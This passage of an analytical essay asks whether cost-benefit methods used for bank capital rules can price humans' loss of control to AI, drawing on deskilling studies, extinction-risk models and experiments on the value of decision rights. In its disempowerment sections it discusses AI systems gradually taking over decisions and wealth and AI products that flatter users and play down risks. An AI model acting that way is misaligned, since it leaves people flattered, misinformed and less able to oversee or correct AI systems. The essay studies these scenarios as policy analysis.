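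The benchmark also relies on the FPC raising the countercyclical buffer in time. The Bank calculated that the buffer would have needed to be between 3.5% and 5% in 2007 for banks to absorb the losses that followed without severely cutting their lending. Many of its warning indicators did not point to danger until 2004 or later, and an increase normally takes effect after 12 months. In 2019 the FPC therefore raised the normal level of the buffer from about 1% to about 2%, so that more of it would already be in place when warning signs appeared.

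In December 2025 the FPC cut the benchmark by one point to 13%. It did this by counting the countercyclical buffer within the underlying 11%, instead of on top of it, and by cutting the allowance for badly measured risks from 2.5 points to 2. The second change has a clear basis, since some of those risks will be measured directly from January 2027 under new international rules called Basel 3.1. But the FPC kept its estimate of the best range at 10% to 14%.

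Most of the new evidence in the review would, if anything, support a higher ratio. The gap between what shareholders and lenders charge banks seemed to have narrowed from the 10 percentage points assumed in 2015, which makes capital cheaper. Recent research suggested that the Modigliani-Miller discount is larger than the Bank had assumed. Several studies found that output remains lower for decades after a crisis. Governments had more debt, which left them less room to respond to the next one. Some evidence supported a lower ratio, since British households and firms had borrowed less and banks had become more careful about whom they lent to.

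The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) gives three reasons for the cut: banks' average risk weights had fallen, some banks had become less important to the system, and regulators measured risk better. The first reason is the least convincing. When risk weights fall, banks need less capital in pounds to meet the same percentage, and the Bank of England put that effect at about £60bn since 2016. If the loans are safer, banks' capital requirements have already fallen to reflect that, so it is hard to see why the percentage should fall too. If the weights understate the risk, the percentage should arguably rise. The Bank of England's July 2026 follow-up paper found some evidence that loans had become safer, but also growth in complex and opaque lending, where errors are more likely.

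The review also estimates that today's capital requirements add about £15bn to GDP a year, or more than £500 per household, compared with the much lower capital that banks had before 2008. This figure does not measure a gain from the cut. The same analysis suggests that lowering the ratio materially below 13% could significantly reduce long-run output, and the loss grows faster the further the ratio falls.

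A lower requirement could also weaken the argument for having a low requirement. Regulators generally set the total of capital and loss-absorbing debt for large banks at twice their minimum capital, so cutting the minimum also lowers that total and makes resolution harder to carry out. But the FPC was able to take off 5 points because it had confidence in resolution.

### The follow-up in 2026

The Bank of England asked for comments and published its response in July 2026. Some respondents argued that the benchmark was already at the low end of the research and that rising risks were a reason to keep it or raise it. Others said banks had come through the pandemic and the energy shock well, so they could manage with less capital. Respondents were also split on resolution, and some pointed to recent bank failures abroad in which the authorities had intervened outside the formal procedure. The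 FPC kept the benchmark at 13%, saying it had already weighed these points.

Banks welcomed the cut as a signal, but several respondents expected it to change little by itself, because actual requirements were already heading towards 13%. Respondents also disagreed about whether lower requirements would produce more loans or just larger dividends. The FPC found no evidence that banks had been restricting loans to protect their capital. It therefore expected any benefit to come mainly through cheaper borrowing, which its cost-benefit analysis already included.

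Its next proposal would lower large banks' required leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, by about 0.2 percentage points. According to *Bank of England sets out plan to ease bank leverage rules*, a Reuters report on Zawya, some members of the FPC worried that this might encourage more borrowing in financial markets and make core British markets less resilient.

Political pressure grew in the autumn. A few weeks before the decision, the finance minister urged regulators to be bolder, according to newmoney's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, a Greek report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Banks had complained about a tax rise, and their trade body, UK Finance, wanted an overhaul that it said would allow £250bn of new lending. The regulators refused the banks' request to lower the normal level of the countercyclical buffer.

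The FPC announced the result on 26 November. Portfolio's *Lazítást jelentett be a bankoknak a Bank of England* (2026), from a Hungarian financial news site, reports that requirements would fall by 0.3 percentage points on average for large banks and by 0.6 for those that lend mainly in Britain. Together with the earlier changes, the cut comes to about half a point and would free up £175bn of lending capacity. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that regulators planned to consult on the details in the first half of 2027.

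The FPC also warned that "Reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability," as quoted in Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, described a growing risk that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble at once, partly because of how companies are financing AI.

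The cost-benefit analysis seems to have worked as a lower limit, giving the FPC a reason to refuse the deeper cuts that a minister and the banks wanted. Both 13% and 14% fell within the range of good answers, so the FPC used its judgement when it chose a point near the bottom of that range.

### The American proposals

American regulators moved in the same direction in March 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), from the bankers' trade association, describes three proposed rules. One would implement the last part of the Basel standards for the largest banks, one would change the surcharge on banks of global importance, and one would adjust the risk weights that most other banks use. Federal Reserve staff estimated the combined effect on required common equity:

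| Group of banks | Change in required common equity |
|---|---|
| Largest and most international (categories I and II) | −4.8% |
| Other large banks (categories III and IV) | −5.2% |
| Smaller banks | −7.8% |

These are percentages of the requirement, not percentage points, so a 4.8% cut would lower a required ratio of 10% to about 9.5%.

The Fed's board voted 6–1 to put the proposals out for public comment, and the three-member board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation approved them unanimously. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that some requirements on low-risk activities had restricted credit and pushed lending to less regulated firms without making banks much safer. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against them, called the proposals "unnecessary and unwise". He thought regulators could refine the surcharge and adopt the Basel rules without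 materially weakening the framework.

Barr had led the previous attempt. In 2023 the same agencies proposed rules that would have raised required common equity at large banks by about 16%. After heavy opposition from the industry, the agencies never completed the rules. In under three years the official proposal went from an increase to a cut, although the Fed's own economists had put the best ratio at 13% or higher.

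That does not prove the cut wrong. An estimate of the best ratio for the whole system cannot settle whether a particular kind of mortgage has too high a risk weight, which is the sort of claim Bowman was making. The Bank of England also calculated that, after adjusting for differences in how the two countries measure risk, American requirements are higher than British ones, so American banks' capital could fall further before reaching the levels that worry the FPC. Even so, a change in who ran the agencies explains the reversal better than any change in the research.

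### Guesswork or discipline?

The 2010 group did not intend its figures to set a requirement. Regulators agreed on 7%, which was below the ratios the group found best, though the stricter definition of capital narrows the gap. Legal scholars and economists have since argued about whether such calculations should have any authority.

In the United States, a court can strike down a rule if the agency has analysed its economic effects badly. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule for this reason. The rule would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. In February 2025 a presidential order extended White House review of major rules to independent financial regulators, including the Fed when it supervises banks but not when it sets interest rates.

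In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), Harvard law professor John Coates tested the method on six financial rules, including the Basel capital requirements. He concluded that precise, reliable figures were not possible and called the results "guesstimation". The calculations depended on causal claims that the data could not support, or on the same contestable economic models that central banks use to set interest rates. Even supporters of cost-benefit analysis do not ask central banks to justify each interest rate decision that way.

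Jeffrey Gordon, in *The Empty Call for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Financial Regulation* (2014), gave a reason why finance might be harder to analyse than pollution. A limit on sulphur emissions does not change how sulphur affects lungs, but a capital rule changes how banks behave. They may move business elsewhere or invent new products to avoid it, so records from before the rule are a poor guide to what happens after it. John Cochrane, an economist often critical of financial regulation, raised similar doubts in *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2014). He argued that the largest effects of such rules spread through the whole economy and through politics, where they are very hard to quantify.

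Eric Posner and Glen Weyl took the opposite view in *Benefit-Cost Paradigms in Financial Regulation* (2014). They thought finance should be easier to analyse than the environment, because its gains and losses are mostly in money and the data are plentiful. A regulator who sets a capital ratio has to trade growth against the risk of crises anyway, and doing so without a calculation hides the trade-off. They wanted agencies to agree on a standard cost for a financial crisis, much as safety regulators use a standard value for preventing a death.

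Cass Sunstein, who had run the White House office that reviews federal rules, accepted in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015) that regulators often lack important facts. But he pointed out that health and environmental agencies have the same problem and still produce useful analysis, by giving ranges and by asking how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to justify a rule.

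The bank capital case supports parts of both positions. Coates is right about precision. The 5-point deduction for resolution came from judgement, and it is five times as large as the cut that the Bank of England spent a year reviewing. Gordon's point also applies to the deduction, since resolution did not exist when the crises in the data took place. Yet the calculations did narrow the dispute. Bankers could previously claim that tougher rules would seriously damage the economy, and opponents could only disagree. Once the calculations existed, both sides had to say which number they rejected, whether it was the cost of a crisis, the response of shareholders or the effect of more expensive loans. One result also held under almost any plausible assumption about those numbers: raising capital ratios from the very low levels of 2007 brought a net gain.

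### Harms that the sums left out

Some of the worst effects of a crisis on people hardly register in lost output. When someone loses a job, GDP falls by roughly what that person used to produce. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann tried to separate the loss of income from the other effects of unemployment. They followed the same working-age men in Germany over several years and compared each man's life satisfaction when he was employed with when he was unemployed, so a generally gloomy temperament could not explain the difference. Unemployment reduced satisfaction sharply, and the part unrelated to money was much larger than the part due to lower income. If the same holds in a banking crisis, counting lost output misses most of the harm to those who lose their jobs.

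Financial crises also change politics. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% would typically reach 13%. Governments lost seats, parliaments split among more parties, and street protests became more common. They did not find effects of this size after ordinary recessions or other severe economic shocks, and suspected the difference arises because people blame financial crises on the failings of elites and resent the bailouts. The effects mostly faded within ten years.

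The evidence on politics is weaker than the evidence on output, because crises do not strike countries at random and 20 countries provide few cases. Economists would also struggle to put a value on avoiding a divided parliament, and none of the regulators' main calculations included one. Regulators did not need it, because lost output alone was enough to justify more capital than banks had in 2007. Counting the distress of unemployment or damage to the political system would only have strengthened the case.

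## Which of these losses would show up as lost output?

To argue against disempowerment the way regulators argued for bank capital, someone would first need to know how much disempowerment would reduce output. That depends on which kind of influence people lose, and in some cases the loss would increase output.

### Democracy and growth

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much richer countries become after they turn democratic. They used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, when the share of democracies rose from 31.5% to 64.1%. They counted a country as democratic only when several published indices agreed, and found 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it.

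Comparing democracies with dictatorships would reveal little, because they differ in many other ways, so the economists tracked each country over time. Even this can mislead, because countries tend to become democratic just after a slump, when output is unusually low. To allow for the slump, the economists predicted each country's GDP per person from its GDP in the previous four years and measured what democracy added.

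In their preferred version, democracy adds 0.787% a year. About 96.3% of each gain carries over into the next year, so the gains build up towards a limit of 0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963), or about 21%. After 25 years the country is about 17% richer than it would have been without democracy. Two other methods gave similar answers. Comparing new democracies with dictatorships whose GDP had recently followed a similar path gave a gain of 20% to 25%. Democracy also spreads across regions in waves, which let the economists isolate changes that began with a country's neighbours and not with its own economy. This method gave a gain of about 25% over 25 years.

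The equation treats losing democracy as the reverse of gaining it, so we can use it to estimate a loss for the bank regulators' formula. Suppose a country permanently stops being a democracy, and its output falls steadily further below what it would have been, until the gap reaches 17% after 25 years and stays there. At the Basel Committee's discount rate of 5%, the loss adds up to about 200% of one year's GDP. The committee's middle estimate of the loss from a banking crisis was 63%. A rule that cut the yearly chance of losing democracy by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about 0.2% of GDP a year, roughly what two extra percentage points of bank capital cost.

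The loss could be much smaller or larger than that. Acemoglu and colleagues ran 12 versions of their main equation, and the long-run gain ranged from 9.9% to 35.6%. All 12 assume that countries which change their system were not already on a different growth path from otherwise similar countries, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a strong assumption. In 2005, John Gerring and colleagues reviewed earlier research and judged that democracy's net effect on growth was negative or null. Acemoglu and colleagues think earlier results may conflict because economists did not allow properly for the slump.

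A yes-or-no measure of democracy also misses a government that slowly becomes less responsive to its citizens while still holding elections. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that provides good services but whose citizens can no longer contest what it does. That state might still count as a democracy, and the estimated loss would then be zero.

The estimate may also stop applying once AI does much of the work. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs, less clear-cut than their main result, that democracies invest more, provide more schooling and health care, and have less unrest. Democracy also raised output more where more people had been to secondary school. Part of the gain in output probably comes from making workers more productive. If AI systems did most of the work, a government that neglected its schools might lose little output. All the data come from economies that needed human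 labour, so they cannot show what would happen in one that did not.

### Doctors who stop practising

Oversight depends on people who can do a job well enough to notice when an AI system gets it wrong. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, lost skill after they began working with AI. In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare how 19 doctors performed without it in the three months before it was installed and the three months after.

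Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to prompts become less focused when they have to work without them.

Lost skill matters most when the software fails. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its software is down for 5% of them. If its doctors have declined as the Polish doctors did, they will find adenomas in 112 of those 500 patients instead of 142, leaving 30 more patients undiagnosed. If many hospitals buy from one supplier, they may all lose the software on the same day, much as banks tend to fail together. An analyst could multiply the yearly chance of a failure by the harm it does, as regulators did for banks.

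The evidence for the decline is thin, though. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The doctors may simply have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The earlier and later patients also differed somewhat, and the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, adds in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

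A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at the start and in 27.2% after the software was withdrawn, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven less experienced doctors did better with the software and then returned to about their starting level, after adjusting for differences between patients. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

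Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Skill may drop while people rely on a system and recover once they give it up. The Polish design is more relevant to estimating the cost of a failure, because a failure hits people who are still relying on the system.

It is still hard to estimate how much output is lost to missed adenomas. Some would become cancers years later, but treating them would count as output. The typical Polish patient was about 60, so many would lose little paid work. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also notes that large studies have yet to show that finding more adenomas with AI leads to fewer cancers and deaths.

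### The problem of sign

Before the clinics bought the software, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% with the software on and 22.4% on days without it. A manager who compared only the last two figures would conclude that the software helped, but even with it the doctors did no better than they had before, and perhaps slightly worse.

Other evidence suggests that the software helps in many places. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with such software and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gap arose because the doctors had already lost some of their unaided skill. But the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports a study that compared hospitals before and after they received the devices, and also tracked hospitals without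 them. Across more than 300,000 examinations, the devices raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22%. If the Polish result is also right, the same software can improve a hospital's measured detection rate while leaving its doctors less able to find adenomas without it.

A whole economy could have the same problem. A banking crisis lowers output, so lost output rises with the harm. But when a firm hands decisions to an AI system that is cheaper or better than its staff, output rises, and an analyst who counts only GDP will record a gain even if people have lost control.

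Imagine a rule that requires a person to review every AI decision on a small-business loan, with the power to overrule it. Suppose that the system fails for a month once every 20 years. A failure costs £600m if lenders have no trained reviewers and £200m if they have, so the rule saves £400m every 20 years, or £20m a year. The other figures are also invented:

| Effect of the rule | Change in yearly output |
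|---|---|
| Reviewers spend time they could have spent on other work | −£120m |
| Businesses get their loans later | −£30m |
| Sound businesses get loans because reviewers correct mistakes | +£40m |
| Failures of the AI system do less damage | +£20m |
| Applicants can ask a person to explain and reverse a refusal | £0 |
| Lenders' staff can still understand and change how lending works | £0 |
| Total | −£90m |

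By this calculation the country should drop the rule and gain £90m a year. The rule exists to produce the last two effects, but they add nothing to the total. If the AI system improves and reviewers correct fewer mistakes, the gain from corrections might fall from £40m to £10m, and the rule would cost £120m a year. The case for review therefore gets weaker as lenders rely more on the system.

The output figures may be right. If reviewers rarely catch a mistake, their time has better uses, and people benefit from the extra output. But someone who thinks control matters has nowhere to enter it. The £0 means only that the effect lies outside GDP, though it looks like an estimate.

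Counting only what people consume, instead of all output, would solve part of the problem. If AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, GDP could rise while people's consumption fell, and the analyst would record this absolute disempowerment as a loss. In relative disempowerment, people consume more than before, so the analyst would still record a gain.

### Putting a price on extinction

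Governments also put a money value on lives, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied this to AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. In slides summarising his results, Jones (2025) reports that people should accept a 33% risk if every doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, they should accept 2% or less.

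*'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary for non-economists, measures the value of a year of life in multiples of what a person consumes in a year today. A year at today's living standard is worth about 6. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, a year with *c* times today's consumption is worth 6 + ln *c*, which is 8.3 for someone ten times richer and keeps rising without limit. In one version where extra consumption loses value faster, the year is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6.9 for someone ten times richer and never exceeds 7. In that version, growth can add at most 1 to the value of each year, while extinction would take away at least 6.

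The acceptable risk rises again if AI also cures diseases. Jones finds that if AI halved death rates, even people who care little for extra consumption should accept a risk of about 25%. This is because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and a death from cancer counts the same as a death from AI.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10m at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he modelled, at least 1% of GDP was worth spending even if people gave no weight to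 future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

This argument has the same form as the case for bank capital, with a probability, a loss in money and a cost to set against them. It works because the loss is death. If AI systems took over every important decision and nobody died, the change in the chance of dying would be zero, and so would the price put on the loss. People in the growth model care only about how much they consume and whether they are alive, so someone who became ten times richer but lost all say over her life and her government would even count as better off.

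An analyst could add the missing harm by assuming that a year of life without influence is worth less than an ordinary year. If it were worth 1% less, losing influence for good would cost each person about $100,000, the same as a 1% chance of death. But studies of how people value their safety don't measure that percentage, and an analyst who guessed it would in effect be guessing the size of the harm. The method does cover the worst outcomes, in which people can no longer get food or energy and die. An analyst would need only the probability of those outcomes to price them, though that probability is itself uncertain.

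### Is losing relative power a harm?

Perhaps a calculation that treats richer people as better off is correct. Some people who think so point to European aristocrats, who lost much of their influence as their countries industrialised. Many did not become poorer, most other people gained, and few would now call the change a disaster. On this view, AI systems could similarly gain influence without making anyone worse off, because a growing economy can leave everybody with more. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains would count too.

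*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough, makes the economic case in more detail. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them, since it is easy to make more computing power, and governments could tax them heavily. The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI systems that reliably pursue people's interests could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and could even increase people's effective control over events.

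The essay concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital. In an invented country of 100 people, output is 100. Everyone works, and they share 60 equally as wages. Ten of them own all the capital and receive the other 40, so an ordinary worker gets 0.6 and an owner gets 4.6. Then AI takes over all the work and output rises to 200. Each owner now gets 20 and the other 90 people get nothing, although GDP has doubled. If the government takes half of the income in tax and divides it equally among everyone, ordinary people get 1 each, two thirds more than they used to earn.

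Those people are richer, but they live on payments from a government that no longer needs them, which is the position Kulveit and colleagues warned about. If there were a 40% chance that the payments would stop, their expected income would be 0.6, no better than before. So even someone who cares only about money has a reason to value relative power, since it makes their income more secure. An analyst could include this loss in a cost-benefit calculation if anyone could estimate the chance that the payments would stop.

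Aristocrats who lost influence also fared differently from country to country. Those in Britain mostly kept their property because courts went on protecting it. In Russia, after the revolution of 1917, aristocrats lost their land and many lost their lives. In both countries, losing influence left them dependent on the restraint of whoever held power next. Defenders of the optimistic view answer that everyone is in this position, since any individual is far weaker than the rest of society, and the law still protects most people's lives and savings. Sceptics doubt that human laws could bind AI systems much more capable than the people enforcing them.

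Human owners might also lose their position slowly. Suppose AI systems could own property and began with half of all wealth, and their wealth grew at 8% a year against 5% for people's. After 50 years people would be about 11 times as rich, but they would own only about a fifth of the total. According to the essay, competition probably would not push anyone to let AI systems own capital, since people can let AI systems invest their money and keep the returns. It puts the chance of extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a disaster caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, at about ten times the chance of a future in which AI systems do what their makers intend and everyone loses power anyway.

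It also argues that a gradual loss leaves time to respond, unlike a sudden seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* also expects resistance, and criticises the gradual scenarios for imagining a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If resistance led to serious conflict, some of the harm would show up as lost output. But people have to notice a loss before they can resist it. Output visibly fell in 2008, whereas GDP would be growing during a gradual loss of influence. Anyone who wanted to slow the change would have to argue for giving up some of that growth.

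The essay also describes how the warning might not get through. In its scenario, about 20 companies develop the most advanced AI systems and hundreds more adapt and sell them. Many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who worry about the trend use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Some who do join in change their beliefs to fit what they are doing.

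## Can a price be read from how people trade control for money?

Revealed preference can put a price on a meadow using nearby house prices, and it can also put a price on risks to life. American policymakers value a life at about $10m, a figure that comes largely from wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, then 10,000 of them together accept $10m for one expected death.

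The value of control might show up in the same way. Suppose a plumber turns down $60,000 a year from a firm and earns $54,000 working for herself. Being her own boss seems to be worth at least $6,000 a year to her, but that may be partly because she likes the hours, expects the business to grow, or thinks she makes better decisions than a manager would. The $6,000 therefore mixes control's instrumental value with what she would pay to be in charge for its own sake. Laboratory experiments try to separate the two by measuring what control earns a person and subtracting it.

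### Two experiments

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had pairs of participants play ten rounds of a game about running a project. One player, the principal, starts each round with the right to run the project and can pass that right to the other, the agent. Whoever then holds the right chooses an effort level and one of two versions of the project, and the two players generally prefer different versions. The effort level sets the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and higher effort costs more.

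The experimenters asked the principal for the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over the right. They did not simply ask whether she would hand it over, because her answer would have depended on how hard she expected him to try. The agent chose his effort privately and got the right if it was at least her minimum. Otherwise she kept it. If she set the minimum too high, she would sometimes keep the right when she would rather have passed it on. Setting it too low meant she would sometimes lose the right when she wanted to keep it. Her best answer was therefore the effort at which she was indifferent between keeping the right and handing it over.

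At that point, keeping control and giving it up are each a bet with known odds and payoffs. The experimenters later showed her both bets without mentioning the game and asked what certain sum each was worth to her. Suppose she valued the bet from keeping control at $10.00 and the bet from giving it up at $11.67. She had treated the two as equal during the game, so being in charge must have been worth $1.67 to her. On average, participants valued the bet from giving up control 16.7% more than the bet from keeping it. Bartling and colleagues found a premium in all ten versions of the game, and it grew with the amount of money at stake.

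In the second experiment, from *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), people chose between two bets, one that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid if a partner answered a different question correctly. Before they knew about the bets, participants had looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated their own or their partner's chance of getting it right. If a woman gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, a bet that pays $20 is worth $10 on average if she bets on herself and $11 if she bets on him. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up $1 to depend on her own answer.

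Going by their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings. Many were overconfident, and if they had not been asked for their estimates, that overconfidence would have looked like a love of control.

The 2012 working paper gives more detail on individuals. It covers 108 people, mostly students at the University of Delaware. Owens and colleagues put the average premium at $0.62 or $1.19 per $20 bet, depending on how they treated people whose choices could also fit a premium of zero. On the stricter count, 45 of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule had no premium, 18 paid for control and six paid to avoid it. When the estimated chances of winning the two bets differed by more than 20 percentage points, almost everyone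 took the better bet.

The size of the effect is less certain than the headline result suggests. In the working paper, the gap between actual and money-maximising choices was 3.6 percentage points, less than half the published gap, although the estimated premium was the same. When participants received more information about their partner, the gap almost disappeared, though the average premium per person did not fall. On the other hand, the experiment may have understated the effect by reminding people of their own estimates while they were choosing, which could have embarrassed some of them into taking the better bet. A separate group who saw only the questions bet on themselves more often.

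### Some people pay to avoid choosing

Freundt, Herz and Kopp ran a larger and simpler test in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They gave each of 1,422 people online a series of choices between lotteries until they could construct two that the person liked equally. Participants then had no financial reason to care who picked between the two, and were asked how much they would pay to pick for themselves rather than have somebody else do it.

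On average, people would pay 5.0% of the lottery's expected value to choose for themselves. About 54% would pay something to choose, 19% would pay nothing, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. Those who wanted to choose offered 14% on average, and those who wanted someone else to choose offered 9%. Freundt and colleagues got similar results from students in a laboratory, and from the half of their online sample whose choices were most consistent.

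The average premium also fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss rather than another person's choice. People may be paying partly to keep other people out of their affairs, in which case they would pay less to keep out a machine. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* reports contrary evidence from 2020 experiments in France and Japan. The desire to rely on oneself was the only significant motive for keeping control, and neither power nor independence from other people mattered. People who want to rely on themselves have as much reason to refuse help from software as from a colleague.

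### Delegating to AI systems

Experiments suggest that people hold on to decisions whether the alternative is a human or an AI. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) paid participants to make hiring decisions and forecasts, and offered them a human agent and an AI agent to delegate to. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents did better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI, so a price for control measured with human agents may be too high when the agent is an AI.

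To measure this reluctance in money, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, varied how much people earned for ceding control to an algorithm. The payment at which someone switches measures how much they dislike ceding control. It also reflects any doubts they have about the algorithm's accuracy, and telling participants how well it performed could change their choices.

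*Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied negotiations in which people could use an AI adviser, which left the decision to them, or an AI delegate, which acted for them. Many preferred the adviser, although it took more mental effort, and some explained that they still had full control. The paper calls this preference a control premium, but that interpretation came after the results were known, and some of the participants who turned AI down altogether did so because they distrusted it.

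How much people value control also depends on the decision. Across three experiments with 841 people, Schaap and colleagues offered participants help with financial and romantic decisions from human and algorithmic agents that left them more or less control. Participants traded control against benefits in both settings but weighed them differently. An economist would therefore need separate prices for control over a pension and control over a marriage, which a lottery experiment does not provide.

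Outside the laboratory, people pay to hand tasks over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median amount people said they would pay for an AI agent was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for personal finance or physical health, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. These amounts reflect both the convenience of the service and whatever people lose by using it. If an agent saves someone $20 worth of time a month and she will pay only $5 for it, she might value the control she loses at $15, or she might doubt that it will save her that much time.

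Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, found that participants would pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they would gain from them, so the amount they paid was less than the benefit. The amount people pay to keep control would also be too low a measure of its value if they underestimated what they stood to lose.

### From a $20 bet to a whole country

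This example takes the laboratory premiums at face value. A hypothetical country has 50 million adults, and each makes decisions involving $20,000 a year that AI systems could take over. Multiplying the premium by the money and the number of adults gives a yearly value for control. If people lost control permanently, they would lose that value every year. The last column gives the present value of those losses at a 3% discount rate.

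| Premium | Per adult, per year | Whole country, per year | Value today of a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Freundt and colleagues) | $1,000 | $50bn | $1.7 trillion |
| 8% (Owens and colleagues, low) | $1,600 | $80bn | $2.7 trillion |
| 15% (Owens and colleagues, high) | $3,000 | $150bn | $5.0 trillion |

A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of this loss by 0.1 percentage points would be worth between $1.7bn and $5bn a year. The bank regulators made the same calculation, using lost output instead of a value for control.

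The estimate depends heavily on the $20,000, which does not come from the experiments. The lower estimate from the quiz could also mean that people pay a flat $0.62 for each decision. Someone who makes one such decision a day would then value control at $226 a year, and the country's total would drop to $11bn. With ten decisions a day, it would be $113bn. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium rises with the stakes, which favours a percentage over a flat sum. But their stakes were small enough for a laboratory to pay, and a person who gives up $1 to back her own quiz answer may not give up $1,000 of a $20,000 income for the same feeling. She might also give up far more if the decision concerned her children.

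A bigger problem is that each of these prices is for a single choice. A participant who lets her partner's answer decide question four still decides question five herself. Most people would pay very little for one more glass of water, but multiplying that price by the number of glasses they drink would greatly understate the value of having water at all. Control may be similar, since someone who has handed over nearly every decision could value the last few much more than the first few.

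The method for valuing lives avoids this, because it measures how much money people want in return for accepting a small risk of death. A matching experiment on control would offer people money to accept, say, a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanently losing the right to run their own affairs. None of the experiments above did so, and researchers in a laboratory could not actually take that right away.

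Adding up the sums also offsets people who want control against people who don't. In the first row of the table, the 54% who want to choose would pay about $75bn a year to do so, and the 27% who would rather not choose would pay about $24bn to avoid it. As long as each person decides for herself, both groups can have what they want. A law that kept humans in charge of certain decisions would satisfy the first group but not the second, and the calculation would subtract from the law's benefits whatever the second group would pay to give up control.

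The last step, from private to collective control, has the least support. In the quiz, a participant who bets on herself determines whether she gets paid, whereas a voter almost never determines who governs and an employee rarely determines what her company does. If people pay for control because they like to rely on themselves, as the French and Japanese results suggest, the premium is weak evidence of what they would pay for a government that answers to voters or for officials who can overrule an AI system. The premium may help to price agency, but pricing democratic responsiveness and oversight would need separate evidence.

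### Conversations that users liked

The experiments assume that people know when they are giving up control, but *Who's in Charge?* suggests that some neither notice nor object. The paper analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors are at Anthropic.

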